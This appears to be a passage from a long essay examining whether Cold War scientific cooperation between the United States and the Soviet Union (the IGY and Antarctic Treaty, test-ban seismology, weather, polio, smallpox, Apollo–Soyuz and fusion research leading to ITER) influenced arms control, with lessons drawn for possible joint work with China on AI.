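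The Soviet delegate at the conference, Vasili Kuznetsov, spoke of "favourable conditions". Beck, in *Fifty years on*, identifies two: the framework that the IGY had provided, and a general improvement in relations, including progress in nuclear talks at Geneva and Khrushchev's visit to the United States that September. As a sceptic would expect, the treaty may have succeeded partly because the two leaders were getting on well that autumn. Beck thinks it fortunate that the treaty was signed before the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane five months later.

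### What officials said in private

In private, American officials sounded much less warm. *The Eisenhower Administration's Formulation of U.S. Antarctic Policy, 1953-1959* (Dobransky, 2014) traces their debate through declassified papers. In 1954, U.S. policy was to settle Antarctic matters among friendly countries and keep the Soviet Union out. In 1955, an official study warned that growing foreign activity threatened American interests in Antarctica, and suggested that the IGY was largely responsible. That September, after Moscow announced its expedition, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, warned that once the Soviets set foot on the continent they would never leave.

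Stassen was right about that. In January 1958, State Department officials told the military chiefs that Moscow might base territorial claims on its IGY stations, according to the department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958). Admiral Arleigh Burke worried that the navy, which was spending heavily at a base in the New Zealand sector, might be "building a house on someone else's lot".

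The decision came on March 6, 1958, and the minutes of the National Security Council (1958), the president's top committee on defense and foreign policy, record the reasoning. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, admitted that he had first wanted to claim a large area of Antarctica and exclude the Soviet Union. He changed his mind because he saw no way to remove the Soviets without force, and other countries would not support shutting them out. He argued that if the Soviets were going to stay, the United States should make sure that nobody could use the continent for military bases over the next twenty years or more. Eisenhower approved the policy even though the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to giving Moscow any say.

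Nobody in that discussion argued that the IGY had made the Soviet Union more trustworthy. Donald Quarles, the acting secretary of defense, urged his colleagues to sign only what they could enforce, and Eisenhower foresaw a "very tough inspection problem". The IGY had helped bring about the treaty by putting Soviet scientists in Antarctica, where the Americans could not dislodge them. This is a kind of carry-over from scientific cooperation to arms control, but it worked through American alarm, which is not what advocates of joint projects usually have in mind.

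The IGY also helped more directly, by giving the United States a reason to delay claiming territory in Antarctica. In June 1957 the administration decided not to announce any claim until the IGY was no longer a major consideration. One official had warned that a claim could damage Soviet cooperation in the research and provoke a Soviet claim in return. The CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958) estimated that the Soviet Union would probably attend a conference if neither superpower had made a claim, but would probably refuse if the United States had claimed land first. The delay therefore kept open the route that led to the treaty.

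These are American papers, and Soviet ones might show something different. The CIA thought Moscow's main interests in Antarctica were science and prestige. If the CIA was right, a treaty that guaranteed research and treated the Soviet Union as an equal offered it most of what it wanted.

### A cheap thing to give up

Another difficulty for advocates is that neither superpower sacrificed much. The American policy of 1954 described Antarctica as having "little or no present economic value and only remote strategic significance". Even Burke, who opposed the treaty plan, doubted that military bases there were practical. The CIA had no evidence of Soviet military interest beyond the possible uses of the scientific data. Beck concludes that governments mainly wanted to deny Antarctica to their rivals, not to put weapons there themselves.

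A race to occupy Antarctica would also have been expensive. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that, at the June meeting, the secretary of defense complained about the cost of Antarctic policy at a time of tight budgets, and Eisenhower doubted that the United States would need any permanent stations after the IGY. Some of the discussion seems to have been about who should pay.

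The territorial disputes gave the other countries their own reason to want a treaty. John Heap, who worked on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years, attributed the treaty largely to a "fear of chaos" over claims. He thought that the parties gained little from the treaty but each stood to lose something without it, and that the negotiators were not being altruistic. Some American officials were just as blunt about the research. Henry Dater, for example, wrote in July 1959 that "science is the shield behind which these activities are carried out".

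With so little at stake, inspection was easy to accept. In May 1959 the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, told the American negotiator Paul Daniels over lunch that he foresaw no major difficulties with it, as the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959) records. The habit of exchanging observers during the IGY does not explain this very well, because the N.Z. Press Association had reported in January 1959 that Moscow had just declined to continue the exchange.

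The Soviet Union wanted a stricter rule on nuclear explosions than some other countries did. Australia and Argentina had proposed that countries give notice and consult before setting off any non-military nuclear device. Phleger reports in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica* that the Soviet delegates preferred a complete ban, partly because exceptions would complicate inspection. Argentina and Chile, which are much closer to Antarctica, also preferred a ban.

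The Arctic offers a rough comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union also did research there during the IGY, but no treaty demilitarized it. The shortest route for bombers and missiles between the two countries ran over the Arctic, and an American polar geographer had described it to the army in 1948 as a straight line of attack. The ban on military activity that followed the IGY applied to Antarctica, where such activity was nearly useless. There were other differences, since the Arctic is mostly ocean and both countries had territory there. Still, joint research was not enough by itself to overcome a strong military interest.

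The Antarctic Treaty formally reaches the highest grade of carry-over, verified limits. But the limits applied to the place where the scientists had been working, and neither superpower had much use for what it gave up. Both conditions would be hard to reproduce with AI. A joint project on crop monitoring would not put Chinese engineers in the data centers where American companies train frontier models, and such models are among the most valuable things either country makes.

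### The nuclear test ban

Nuclear testing was a much harder subject, and the pressure to stop it began before the IGY. Corden traces the first proposal to stop testing to Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, in 1954. A month earlier, an American hydrogen bomb had exposed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to fallout. By 1958, international demands for a ban had led to talks on whether countries could detect cheating.

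The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21, 1958, while the IGY was still under way. Experts from East and West were to decide what instruments could detect and leave the politics to others. The Soviet Union had threatened to boycott the meeting shortly before it began. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes a single Western team, with members from the United States, Britain, France and Canada, and separate delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania.

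Explosions in the atmosphere were fairly easy to detect because they leave radioactive debris and send out pressure waves. An underground explosion may be detectable from a distance only by its tremor, and earthquakes cause thousands of tremors every year. Seismologists hoped to tell the two apart by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so each station should record a push. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, so some stations record a push and others a pull. But background noise can hide the first movement of a weak tremor.

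The experts did agree on a report. They proposed 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land and about ten on ships, and thought this network could identify most explosions down to about five kilotons, roughly a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would visit the sites of suspicious tremors. But politics had affected the discussions. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, found that Soviet and American scientists disagreed along national lines about the instruments, the theories and how to interpret the data.

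The agreement soon ran into trouble because the experts had relied on data from just one underground nuclear test, which the United States had carried out in Nevada in September 1957. More American tests in autumn 1958 produced weaker tremors than expected, so small explosions would be harder to tell from earthquakes. When the United States presented the new results in January 1959, Soviet negotiators at first refused to reopen the experts' conclusions.

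A plan for joint research on detection went badly too. In June 1960 the Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, suddenly announced that his country would not carry out any underground explosions for the research. According to *Atom Ban Talks*, a press report from that month, some Western officials suspected that Moscow wanted to take the subject away from the experts because they might reach "too much agreement". Even if the officials were wrong, their suspicion shows that agreement among scientists could have only limited influence.

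By early 1963 the two governments were arguing about how many times a year inspectors could visit the site of an unexplained tremor. The Americans wanted seven visits, and the Soviets, who regarded inspection as a cover for spying, would allow no more than three. Neither military was eager to give up testing anyway. The treaty the governments signed that summer therefore did not ban underground tests. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could monitor with its own equipment from outside the other's territory. Richards and Zavales argue in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the most important technical problems in monitoring a complete ban had all come to light between 1958 and 1963.

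In 1959 the Soviet Union accepted unlimited inspection of its Antarctic stations, but over the next four years it would not accept seven visits a year at home. If the IGY had built trust about inspection, it should have made the Soviet Union more willing to accept those visits. Soviet willingness to admit inspectors depended on what they might see, and cooperation in Antarctica did not change that.

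The list of signatories doesn't support the idea that IGY cooperation carried over into arms control either. France took a full part in the IGY but refused to sign the 1963 treaty, as did China, which had stayed out of the IGY. With so few nuclear powers this proves little, but the countries that shared geophysical data did not all take the same position on testing.

The link through people is stronger. In 1959 Berkner, who had helped think up the IGY, chaired the American panel that studied how to improve seismic detection. He was an obvious choice because he knew how to organize measurements across dozens of countries. The IGY also gave seismologists more stations and some experience exchanging standardized data. But they had already been studying earthquakes from a distance for decades, and the methods discussed at Geneva did not depend on the IGY.

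The benefits seem to have gone mostly from arms control to science. Berkner's panel called for much more money for seismology, and in the 1960s the United States paid for a worldwide network of standard seismographs because it wanted to detect nuclear tests. Earth scientists then used the records to map the boundaries of tectonic plates.

The test ban therefore offers little evidence that the International Geophysical Year contributed more to arms control than people and working methods. American and Soviet seismologists did help their governments verify limits on underground explosions, but not until the 1980s, when they set up instruments near each other's nuclear test sites.

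## What did American–Soviet work on weather, health and space change?

While American and Soviet diplomats argued about nuclear inspections, their countries began a series of civilian projects that look much more like today's proposals for AI than the International Geophysical Year does. Over three decades, they exchanged weather data, tested vaccines, studied pollution and docked two spacecraft in orbit. They also signed several arms agreements, so it is possible to check which came first.

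### Weather satellites and the "cold line"

In 1962 President John F. Kennedy proposed to Nikita Khrushchev that their countries run a weather satellite system together. Each would launch satellites into complementary orbits, and forecasters worldwide would receive the data, according to Ezell and Ezell's *The Partnership* (1978), a history published by the American space agency, NASA. Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, and Anatoly Blagonravov, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, negotiated the details. According to the U.S. State Department, they agreed on June 8, 1962, to cooperate on weather, the earth's magnetic field and radio experiments with an American satellite called Echo.

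Four months later, Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the two countries close to war, but Dryden and Blagonravov kept meeting. The U.S. Air Force memo *Dryden-Blagonravov Talks* (March 1963) notes that satellite data had to arrive within about six hours to be useful for forecasting. It also notes that an Air Force officer had helped write the American negotiating paper, so the military was involved even in the weather work.

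The first joint experiment used Echo II, a balloon 41 meters across that NASA launched in January 1964. Soviet observatories photographed it inflating, and a Soviet station near Gorki took part in 34 radio exercises with the British observatory at Jodrell Bank. But the signals went in only one direction, and the Soviets provided no radar data, though they had never promised any. Dryden told the Senate that the technical benefits were modest but that the experiment had been a useful exercise in organizing something together.

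In October 1964 weather data began to flow along a cable between Moscow and Suitland, Maryland, called the "cold line" to distinguish it from the emergency "hot line". It carried no Soviet satellite data until August 1966. The Press' *Russian Move Welcomed* reported that the first transmission pleasantly surprised American weather officials. The World Meteorological Organization had set up the World Weather Watch in 1963, with main centers in Washington, Moscow and Melbourne. The Watch outlasted the Cold War, and national forecasters still depend on the data it circulates.

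That institution has lasted, but it did little to open up more sensitive work. In 1965 Dryden described the relationship as "limited coordination of programs and exchange of information rather than true cooperation". Ezell and Ezell report that the Soviets had not responded to any proposal that would have given Americans a close look at Soviet equipment. Rockets were still as secret as in 1955, when Soviet delegates refused to discuss them.

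The hot line was a confidence-building measure, but it cannot have grown out of the cold line, the weather link between the two countries. Their governments agreed to the hot line in June 1963, after the missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages traveled, and the cold line opened 16 months later.

A better candidate is the Outer Space Treaty of January 1967, which forbids countries to put nuclear weapons in orbit. It came after the first exchanges and also concerned space. But both governments had already supported a United Nations resolution against such weapons in October 1963, when the joint weather program had produced little beyond agreements. Bombs in orbit also offered few advantages over missiles on the ground, so the superpowers, as in Antarctica, were giving up something that neither badly wanted.

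James Webb, the head of NASA, had a different theory of why the Soviets might cooperate. In a speech in May 1964, he said that the further ahead the United States was in space, the more willing they might become to work with it. On that view, cooperation results from American strength, and a few years of exchanging satellite pictures of clouds would not change much.

### Polio and smallpox

Medical cooperation achieved far more. In early 1956 the virologist Mikhail Chumakov led a Soviet team on a tour of American polio research. The team visited Albert Sabin's laboratory in Cincinnati, where he was working on an oral vaccine made from weakened live virus. Many American children had already received Jonas Salk's injected vaccine, so Sabin needed to run large trials elsewhere. Sabin worked with Chumakov and other Soviet colleagues to test the vaccine on 10 million children, and about 100 million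 people under 20 eventually received it, according to *Vaccine Diplomacy*.

Security officials on both sides had doubts about the vaccine exchange. The State Department and the FBI approved it, although the Department of Defense warned that the materials could help in making biological weapons, according to Vargha's *Between East and West* (2014). In Moscow, the secret police also objected, but Anastas Mikoyan, a member of the ruling Politburo, overruled them, according to TheArticle's *The vaccine and the Iron Curtain*. Even a children's vaccine was dual-use, and the exchange went ahead because senior officials supported it.

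Vargha's own research is on Hungary, where polio paralyzed nearly 2,300 children in 1957. The government imported Salk's vaccine from the West and then, in 1959, Sabin's from the Soviet Union. After 1963 Hungary had only a few cases a year. Vargha concludes that the fight against polio allowed open cooperation but also reinforced the surrounding hostility. When a faulty batch of Salk's vaccine gave some Californians polio in 1955, for example, a Hungarian party newspaper accused Washington of using children as guinea pigs.

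The polio work led to no security agreement. Within three years of the main trials, the superpowers quarreled over the U-2 spy plane, the Berlin Wall and Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Smallpox eradication is the more famous success. In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed eradicating the disease worldwide at the annual assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) in Minneapolis. The Soviet Union promised 25 million doses of vaccine a year. Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* describes the Americans as unenthusiastic. They were paying for a rival campaign against malaria, which had no role for the Soviets. For several years the smallpox program had five staff and a budget of $100,000 to $200,000.

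By 1965 the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries. President Lyndon Johnson wanted an inexpensive way to show goodwill, and announced that the United States would help end smallpox within a decade. At home, officials gave a more self-interested reason, with one arguing that the "best breeding place for Communism is disease and poverty".

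The smallpox campaign began in earnest in 1967, when the disease was killing about two million people a year. The last natural outbreak ended in 1977. The Soviet Union provided nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly 2 billion vaccine doses. The United States paid $25 million of the $98 million cost directly, and more through international organizations. Manela calls the campaign arguably the most successful collaboration between the superpowers in the Cold War.

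Some trust developed between the people in charge. Soviet officials had wanted a Russian to lead the program and were unhappy when the job went to an American, Donald Henderson. The following May, Henderson nervously asked Dmitry Venediktov, the head of the Soviet delegation, whether the Soviets would keep supplying vaccine. Venediktov replied that his side had checked Henderson's background and was satisfied that "you are honest and a good scientist". When some Soviet vaccine was of poor quality, Henderson settled the matter privately to avoid embarrassing anyone.

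Manela thinks the cooperation worked partly because senior leaders paid so little attention to it. Once the Kremlin and the White House had approved the campaign, mid-level health officials could carry it out, and the WHO could take credit that neither superpower would have given the other. This obscurity protected Henderson and Venediktov from politics, but it also kept them away from the people who negotiated about weapons, which is a problem for anyone who wants such projects to influence arms control.

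### The smallpox weapon

In the same years, the Soviet Union had a secret smallpox weapon. Zilinskas (2016) describes the weapons program in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, drawing on interviews with scientists who had worked in it. Soviet military scientists turned several diseases into weapons after the Second World War. Smallpox was perhaps the most powerful, and it would most likely have been used against Americans who had survived a nuclear war.

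| Year | Campaign against smallpox | Soviet weapons program |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | The WHO's funded campaign begins | A secret decree calls for preparations for chemical and biological war |
| 1971 | Vaccinators keep working during the war over Bangladesh | Smallpox breaks out in Aralsk, possibly after a weapons test. A secret edict orders military work on biotechnology |
| 1972 | Washington and Moscow sign a health agreement in May | Moscow signs the treaty banning biological weapons in April, while already violating it |
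| 1977 | The last natural outbreak ends | The program continues |
| 1992 | | President Boris Yeltsin admits that the program broke the treaty |

Aralsk was a port on the Aral Sea, not far from the island where the army tested biological weapons. In *Release of a Secret Soviet Smallpox Report*, Tucker and Zilinskas (2002) suggested that an open-air test had caused the outbreak. Petr Burgasov, a retired general who had been a leading figure in the weapons program, had recently told a Moscow newspaper much the same thing. According to RFE/RL, he said that the army had been testing a strong strain and that civilians had died.

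Zhdanov, who had proposed smallpox eradication in 1958, seems to have later worked on the Soviet biological weapons program. By 1973 he was chairing a council on molecular biology that a deputy, Igor Domaradskij, later called the "brains" of the program. Capital Research Center's *Deception & Misdirection*, a polemical account from a conservative American group, takes this from Domaradskij's memoir and quotes a journalist who wrote that Zhdanov had "thoroughly charmed" American colleagues. Trust might carry over from a harmless project to a dangerous subject through people who work on both, but Zhdanov seems to have helped the weapons program rather than efforts to limit it. The Americans' good opinion of him was also a poor guide to what his government was doing.

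The Soviet Union may still have been sincere about eradication. It had hundreds of cases a year from travelers who brought the disease across its long southern borders, and it gave away an enormous amount of vaccine. Very few officials knew about the secret weapons program, and most of the Soviet doctors in the campaign probably didn't. One part of a state can be an excellent partner against a disease while another part prepares to spread it. The Soviet Union is a real case of an untrustworthy rival that behaved well in a harmless project, as 90% of such rivals did in the invented example.

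Moscow was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system. The health campaign did not produce that treaty either. Britain had proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968, and President Richard Nixon ended the American program in 1969, partly because the weapons seemed to have little military use.

American openness did not reassure the Soviets much either, partly because the KGB contradicted it. Nixon's government let journalists watch as it destroyed its biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a group through former weapons laboratories that the Americans were converting to cancer research, and afterwards complained that the visit had been superficial. Scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories told Zilinskas and a colleague that the KGB had insisted at compulsory briefings that the United States was still developing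 biological weapons.

### The Moscow summit of 1972

When Nixon visited Moscow in May 1972, the two governments signed agreements on the environment and on medicine and public health on May 23, and on space and on science and technology on May 24. On May 26, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a treaty limiting defenses against ballistic missiles and an interim agreement that capped the number of missile launchers.

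The two countries signed the civilian science agreements only two or three days before the arms agreements, which they had been negotiating since November 1969. Even NASA's *U.S.-Soviet Agreement* (1971), an earlier deal with the Soviet Academy to trade moon samples and improve the exchange of weather data, came more than a year after the arms talks began. Verifying the arms agreements did not depend on joint science, since each country counted the other's missiles with its own satellites. The obvious explanation is that the leaders had decided to improve relations and approved both kinds of agreement as part of that policy.

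A reported remark by Brezhnev gives some evidence of what he wanted from this cooperation. Zilinskas quotes him as telling the Politburo in 1971 that Communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" because they needed Western credit, farming and technology. He reportedly added that massive military programs would continue and that by the mid-1980s the Soviet Union could be more aggressive again. Brezhnev was answering opponents of détente and may have been telling them what they wanted to hear. But if he meant it, his interest in scientific cooperation was not a sign of good intentions.

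The environmental agreement influenced policy in its own field. Anisimov, Nyland and Sergunin consider it one of the most successful examples of American–Soviet collaboration. Its scientists were advising senior policymakers in both countries about climate change well before the UN's climate panel existed. This is an example of the easiest kind of carry-over, in which research on one environmental problem leads to advice on another.

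### Apollo–Soyuz

The space agreement turned a plan for a joint flight into a full project. In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft and a Soviet Soyuz launched separately, met in orbit and docked. Ezell and Ezell point out that nearly everyone preparing for the mission at NASA had joined the agency to help keep America ahead of the Soviet Union. For this mission they had to build and test equipment with the Soviets.

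The joint space work went slowly at first. At a meeting in Houston, Pete Frank, who chaired one working group, complained in his notes that the translations "cannot be trusted" and that jargon took up much of the time. Others found that diagrams and pictures helped. In 1974, *Aviation Week* articles based on conversations with astronauts rated parts of Soyuz below the Mercury capsules that Americans had flown almost 13 years earlier.

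Even so, the engineers worked closely on each other's hardware, which Dryden could not get them to do in 1965. Of the cases here, this is the clearest advance from shallow to deep cooperation within a field. The weather exchange may have helped, because the two space agencies knew each other by then. But the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *Revisiting 1975's Apollo-Soyuz Mission* stresses that the joint mission began with the explicit political will of Nixon and Brezhnev.

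The Apollo–Soyuz mission doesn't seem to have affected arms control. Gerald Ford, who had succeeded Nixon, settled the outline of the next missile agreement with Brezhnev at Vladivostok in November 1974, eight months before the mission flew. The two countries didn't sign the resulting treaty until June 1979, almost four years after the flight.

The Apollo–Soyuz mission established a way of working in space that was the model for American flights to the Russian space station Mir in the 1990s and then for the International Space Station. In July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the two space agencies agreed to carry each other's crews, and they have extended that arrangement to 2027. The USC Center on Public Diplomacy argues that Apollo–Soyuz was never meant to resolve the conflicts between the two countries' security strategies. The International Space Station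 has not resolved them either, but it shows that a joint project can last when each side depends on the other to keep it running.

### After Afghanistan

Between 1972 and 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed 11 agreements on civilian science and technology. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter left the agreements in force but postponed most high-level meetings and cut back joint activity. The US National Academy of Sciences suspended joint seminars for six months in 1980, after the Soviet government sent the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov into internal exile.

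The Reagan administration went further. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, it let three of the 11 agreements lapse, those on space, energy, and general science and technology. It ended a fourth, on transportation, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983. Those events were unrelated to the quality of the research.

The environmental and health agreements survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, as did the exchange of weather data through the World Weather Watch. The WHO certified the end of smallpox in 1980, a few months after the invasion. Contacts between the two countries' academies of sciences also continued, though the renewal that officials prepared in 1984 took another two years to complete. This is only partly encouraging for joint work on AI. American officials worried at the time that exchanges were giving Moscow useful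 technology, and any AI project with China would raise the same worry more than a study of polluted lakes did.

In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their land-based medium-range missiles, with extensive inspections. It was the most ambitious arms agreement of the Cold War up to that point, and it came after official scientific cooperation had shrunk. The treaty evidently did not require a large program of harmless joint science, though a smaller one might still have helped.

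### Did the exchanges change minds?

Jack Matlock advised Reagan on the Soviet Union and became ambassador to Moscow in 1987, so he saw both the scientific exchanges and the diplomacy up close. The political scientist Olga Krasnyak, who studied Matlock's papers, reports his view that personal contacts affect how people think when they make decisions, and that years of meetings between scientists and engineers laid a foundation for cooperation. Krasnyak credits the exchanges with keeping relations alive and preparing the ground for arms agreements, including the one signed in 1987.

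The examples from 1985, though, are mostly discussions of weapons. That January an American group went to Moscow, where its hosts included Georgi Arbatov, an academic with real influence on Soviet foreign policy. In September a Soviet group came to Philadelphia. They discussed missiles in Europe and Reagan's plan for defenses in space. One American participant, Jonathan Dean, reported that the Soviets considered the plan a bid for military supremacy and that nobody could persuade them otherwise. Meetings like these may well have helped, if only by showing each side what the other feared. But they were talks with well-connected people about the dangerous subject itself, so they provide very little evidence about the value of cooperating on vaccines or weather satellites.

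Krasnyak also notes that the CIA and the KGB kept scientific contacts under their control. A Soviet scientist who came home with a better opinion of Americans was not free to act on it.

Several recent writers still defend scientific exchange with rivals. Hotez (2017), in *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy*, hoped that the record of joint vaccine work could help restore dialogue with Russia. Gluckman (2026), in *Science diplomacy*, expects such exchange to become more valuable as international institutions weaken, but calls for a "pragmatic use" of it. George Washington University's *Science Diplomacy in an Era of Disruption* (2026) reports that the two societies that popularized science diplomacy in 2010, Britain's Royal Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, now consider their original framework a product of a more optimistic time.

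Historians have been harsher. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Olšáková and Robinson (2022) wrote in *Seeing Past the Naiveté of Science Diplomacy to Discern Its Benefits* that science diplomacy had not lived up to its reputation as a channel that never closes. They think its main purpose, like that of any diplomacy, is to serve national interests, and that it is better at bringing allies together than at stopping a war. In *Can science diplomacy keep up with a world in crisis?*, Robinson, Adamson and colleagues (2025) criticized even the two societies' revised framework for playing down the realities of power and politics.

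The review presented in Edinburgh in July 2026, *Science diplomacy and the improvement of the world order*, is by Pierre-Bruno Ruffini of the University of Le Havre Normandy. Ruffini observes that people rarely produce evidence for the optimistic view, and searched the existing literature on six cases for some. Besides polio, Apollo–Soyuz and the North Korean volcano, the cases include SESAME, a particle accelerator in Jordan that Israeli, Iranian and Arab scientists share, and American exchanges with Cuba. Ruffini provisionally finds that politics shapes science much more than the reverse. The choice of cases makes this finding more convincing, because advocates themselves like to cite these examples. If cooperation regularly improved relations between rivals, the improvement ought to show up here.

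Less famous cases fit the same pattern. Two appear in the program for the Edinburgh meeting's sessions on science diplomacy (STAND, 2026). Lisa Yoshikawa's paper covers a joint American and Japanese biological expedition to Micronesia in 1935 and 1936, which collected 15,000 specimens. While it was under way, Japan abandoned the London Naval Treaty, which had limited the two countries' fleets. Shigeo Kato's paper covers a research institute in Shanghai that Japan's foreign ministry founded in 1931, partly to ease tensions with China, which it failed to do.

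Ruffini concedes that open channels have some diplomatic use. For example, Giacomo Simoncelli, also on the Edinburgh program, describes how British and Soviet virologists cooperated on influenza research after Britain expelled about a hundred Soviet officials for spying in 1971. Countries such as East Germany, which many governments did not recognize, also used work with the WHO to gain acceptance. These were political effects, but on recognition and contact rather than weapons. Of Ruffini's six cases, the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West met to discuss nuclear weapons, probably have the best claim to have influenced arms control.

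## Did fusion research and ITER bring rivals closer on security?

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that seven members are building at Cadarache in southern France. The members are the European Union, the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan and South Korea. In fusion, the process that powers the sun, hydrogen nuclei join to form helium and release energy. The hydrogen has to be so hot that no solid wall could hold it, so magnets will confine it inside a doughnut-shaped chamber called a tokamak. ITER won't generate electricity, but later fusion power stations might if it works.

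ITER is one of the few projects that include the United States, Russia and China as partners, and it is often cited as an example of science diplomacy. Åberg (2021) notes in *The ways and means of ITER* that ITER is the first example in a book by Ruffini, whose later review found little evidence that joint science improves relations between rivals.

### From secrecy to a design study

Fusion research began in secret because the hydrogen bomb also relies on fusion. In 1956 Igor Kurchatov, who had led the Soviet atomic bomb project, told some 300 physicists at Harwell in England that his country had been working on controlled fusion for six years. ITER's *60 years ago* recounts that the British learned Soviet research had followed very similar lines to their own. By 1958 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had declassified their work on controlled fusion. Åberg thinks fusion suited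 diplomacy because it was prestigious but carried no "short-term risks", as usable results were decades away.

In 1968 the Soviet physicist Lev Artsimovich announced that T-3, a tokamak in Moscow, had reached 10 million degrees. Western laboratories doubted it, so Artsimovich invited British physicists to check. ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer* explains that the Soviets stood to gain confirmation, and the British a spectacular place to try out their measuring technique.

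In 1969 the British brought their own laser to Moscow, fired it through the hot gas and measured the light that the electrons scattered. Faster electrons spread the light over a wider range of wavelengths, so the spread gives the temperature. Their results, published in *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), correspond to roughly 1 to 12 million degrees. They showed that Artsimovich had been right, and laboratories elsewhere turned to tokamaks.

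This was a kind of inspection, in which specialists from the other side of the Cold War checked a claim with instruments they trusted. It was easier for Moscow to accept than the test-ban inspections it had resisted in 1963, because the Soviet physicists wanted their visitors to confirm the claim, whereas an arms inspector looks for something the host may want to hide.

The British paper appeared in November 1969, the month American and Soviet negotiators began talks on strategic weapons, but Britain took no part in those talks. In *A fusion of minds*, Corfield (2013) credits British–Soviet scientific work with easing Cold War tensions and paving the way for ITER, though the claim about ITER is much easier to support.

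American–Soviet work on fusion grew after Nixon and Brezhnev signed an atomic energy agreement in June 1973. In 1978 the Soviet Union proposed designing a large tokamak with the United States, Western Europe and Japan. The resulting study, INTOR, never led to a machine. Evgeny Velikhov, who had run the Soviet fusion program since 1973, recalls in Petrov (2015), *Evgeny Velikhov*, that INTOR began during a thaw and that relations worsened again when the war in Afghanistan started.

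### An American official who feared spillover

The fusion exchanges then stopped for nearly two years, according to American papers from 1983 in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements*. When the exchanges resumed, the United States limited them to theory, experimental physics and closely related technology. They had never covered inertial confinement, the other main approach to fusion, because most of that work was classified.

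Some trust developed among the physicists. The US Department of Energy reported that Soviet scientists were reluctant to discuss failures unless they knew and trusted the person they were talking to. By 1979 most of the American scientists saw the exchanges as a burden, but after 11 exchanges in 1982 they valued them again.

Diplomats instead valued the exchanges as a political tool. The State Department wanted to renew the atomic energy agreement partly so that it could tighten or relax the exchanges as the political situation changed.

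John Lenczowski, on the staff of the National Security Council, used Haas's word "spillover" to warn about the unwanted effects of any exchange agreement. He thought an official agreement would encourage private exchanges that the government could not control and would signal a return to détente. His warning is weak evidence for the kind of carry-over that advocates hope for, because he feared Soviet spies and propagandists, not an unwise arms treaty.

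### The Geneva summit

After Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, Velikhov suggested that he propose a joint fusion reactor to President François Mitterrand on a visit to Paris that autumn. Just before the visit, Velikhov tried out the idea on Michael Roberts, a friend at the US Department of Energy, who was sure nothing would come of it. But Mitterrand liked the proposal. On October 25, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed the project to the American secretary of state, George Shultz, according to Casey and Nall (1985), *Proposed US-USSR Prototype Magnetic Fusion Reactor*.

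Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, and his deputy Richard Perle opposed the joint fusion project. According to ITER's *Conceived in Geneva, born in Reykjavik, baptized in Vienna*, some American officials expected the work to be militarily useful to the Soviets.

Reagan and Gorbachev nevertheless endorsed international cooperation on fusion when they met in Geneva in November. The endorsement is the last item in The American Presidency Project's *Joint Soviet-United States Statement on the Summit Meeting in Geneva* (1985), far below the passage on nuclear weapons, and it commits neither country to build anything. The Los Angeles Times' *Agreements Reported on 5 Relatively Minor Issues* covered it alongside cultural exchanges and new consulates.

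The leaders may still have hoped that projects like this would help with harder subjects. The American record shows that Gorbachev told Reagan on November 20 that closer bilateral relations would contribute to trust (US State Department, *Cold War*, 1985). Reagan instead spoke of building trust by complying with existing agreements. Roberts remembers hearing that Reagan supported the fusion project because American and Soviet engineers would live and work together (Degitz, *Michael Roberts*, 2015).

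But Gorbachev also said at that meeting that claiming progress on arms would distort the truth. Fusion was probably useful at the time because it gave the two leaders something to announce.

### Which came first?

The arms talks were already under way by then, as a comparison of dates makes clear.

| Date | Fusion | Arms control |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–79 | Moscow proposes the study that becomes INTOR | The two countries sign a treaty limiting strategic weapons in June 1979 |
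| 1980–81 | American–Soviet exchanges stop for nearly two years | Talks on medium-range missiles begin in November 1981 |
| 1982–83 | Exchanges resume | Soviet negotiators walk out of the missile talks in November 1983 |
| January 1985 | | The two governments agree to new talks on nuclear and space weapons |
| October–November 1985 | Moscow proposes a joint reactor, and the Geneva summit endorses cooperation | The summit calls for early progress, including on medium-range missiles |
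| October 1986 | The Reykjavik summit confirms the fusion initiative | The same summit gives the missile talks a strong push |
| October 1987 | Four parties tentatively agree to design ITER together | |
| December 1987 | The Washington summit statement mentions fusion | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the treaty on medium-range missiles |
| 1988–90 | The first joint design work | |

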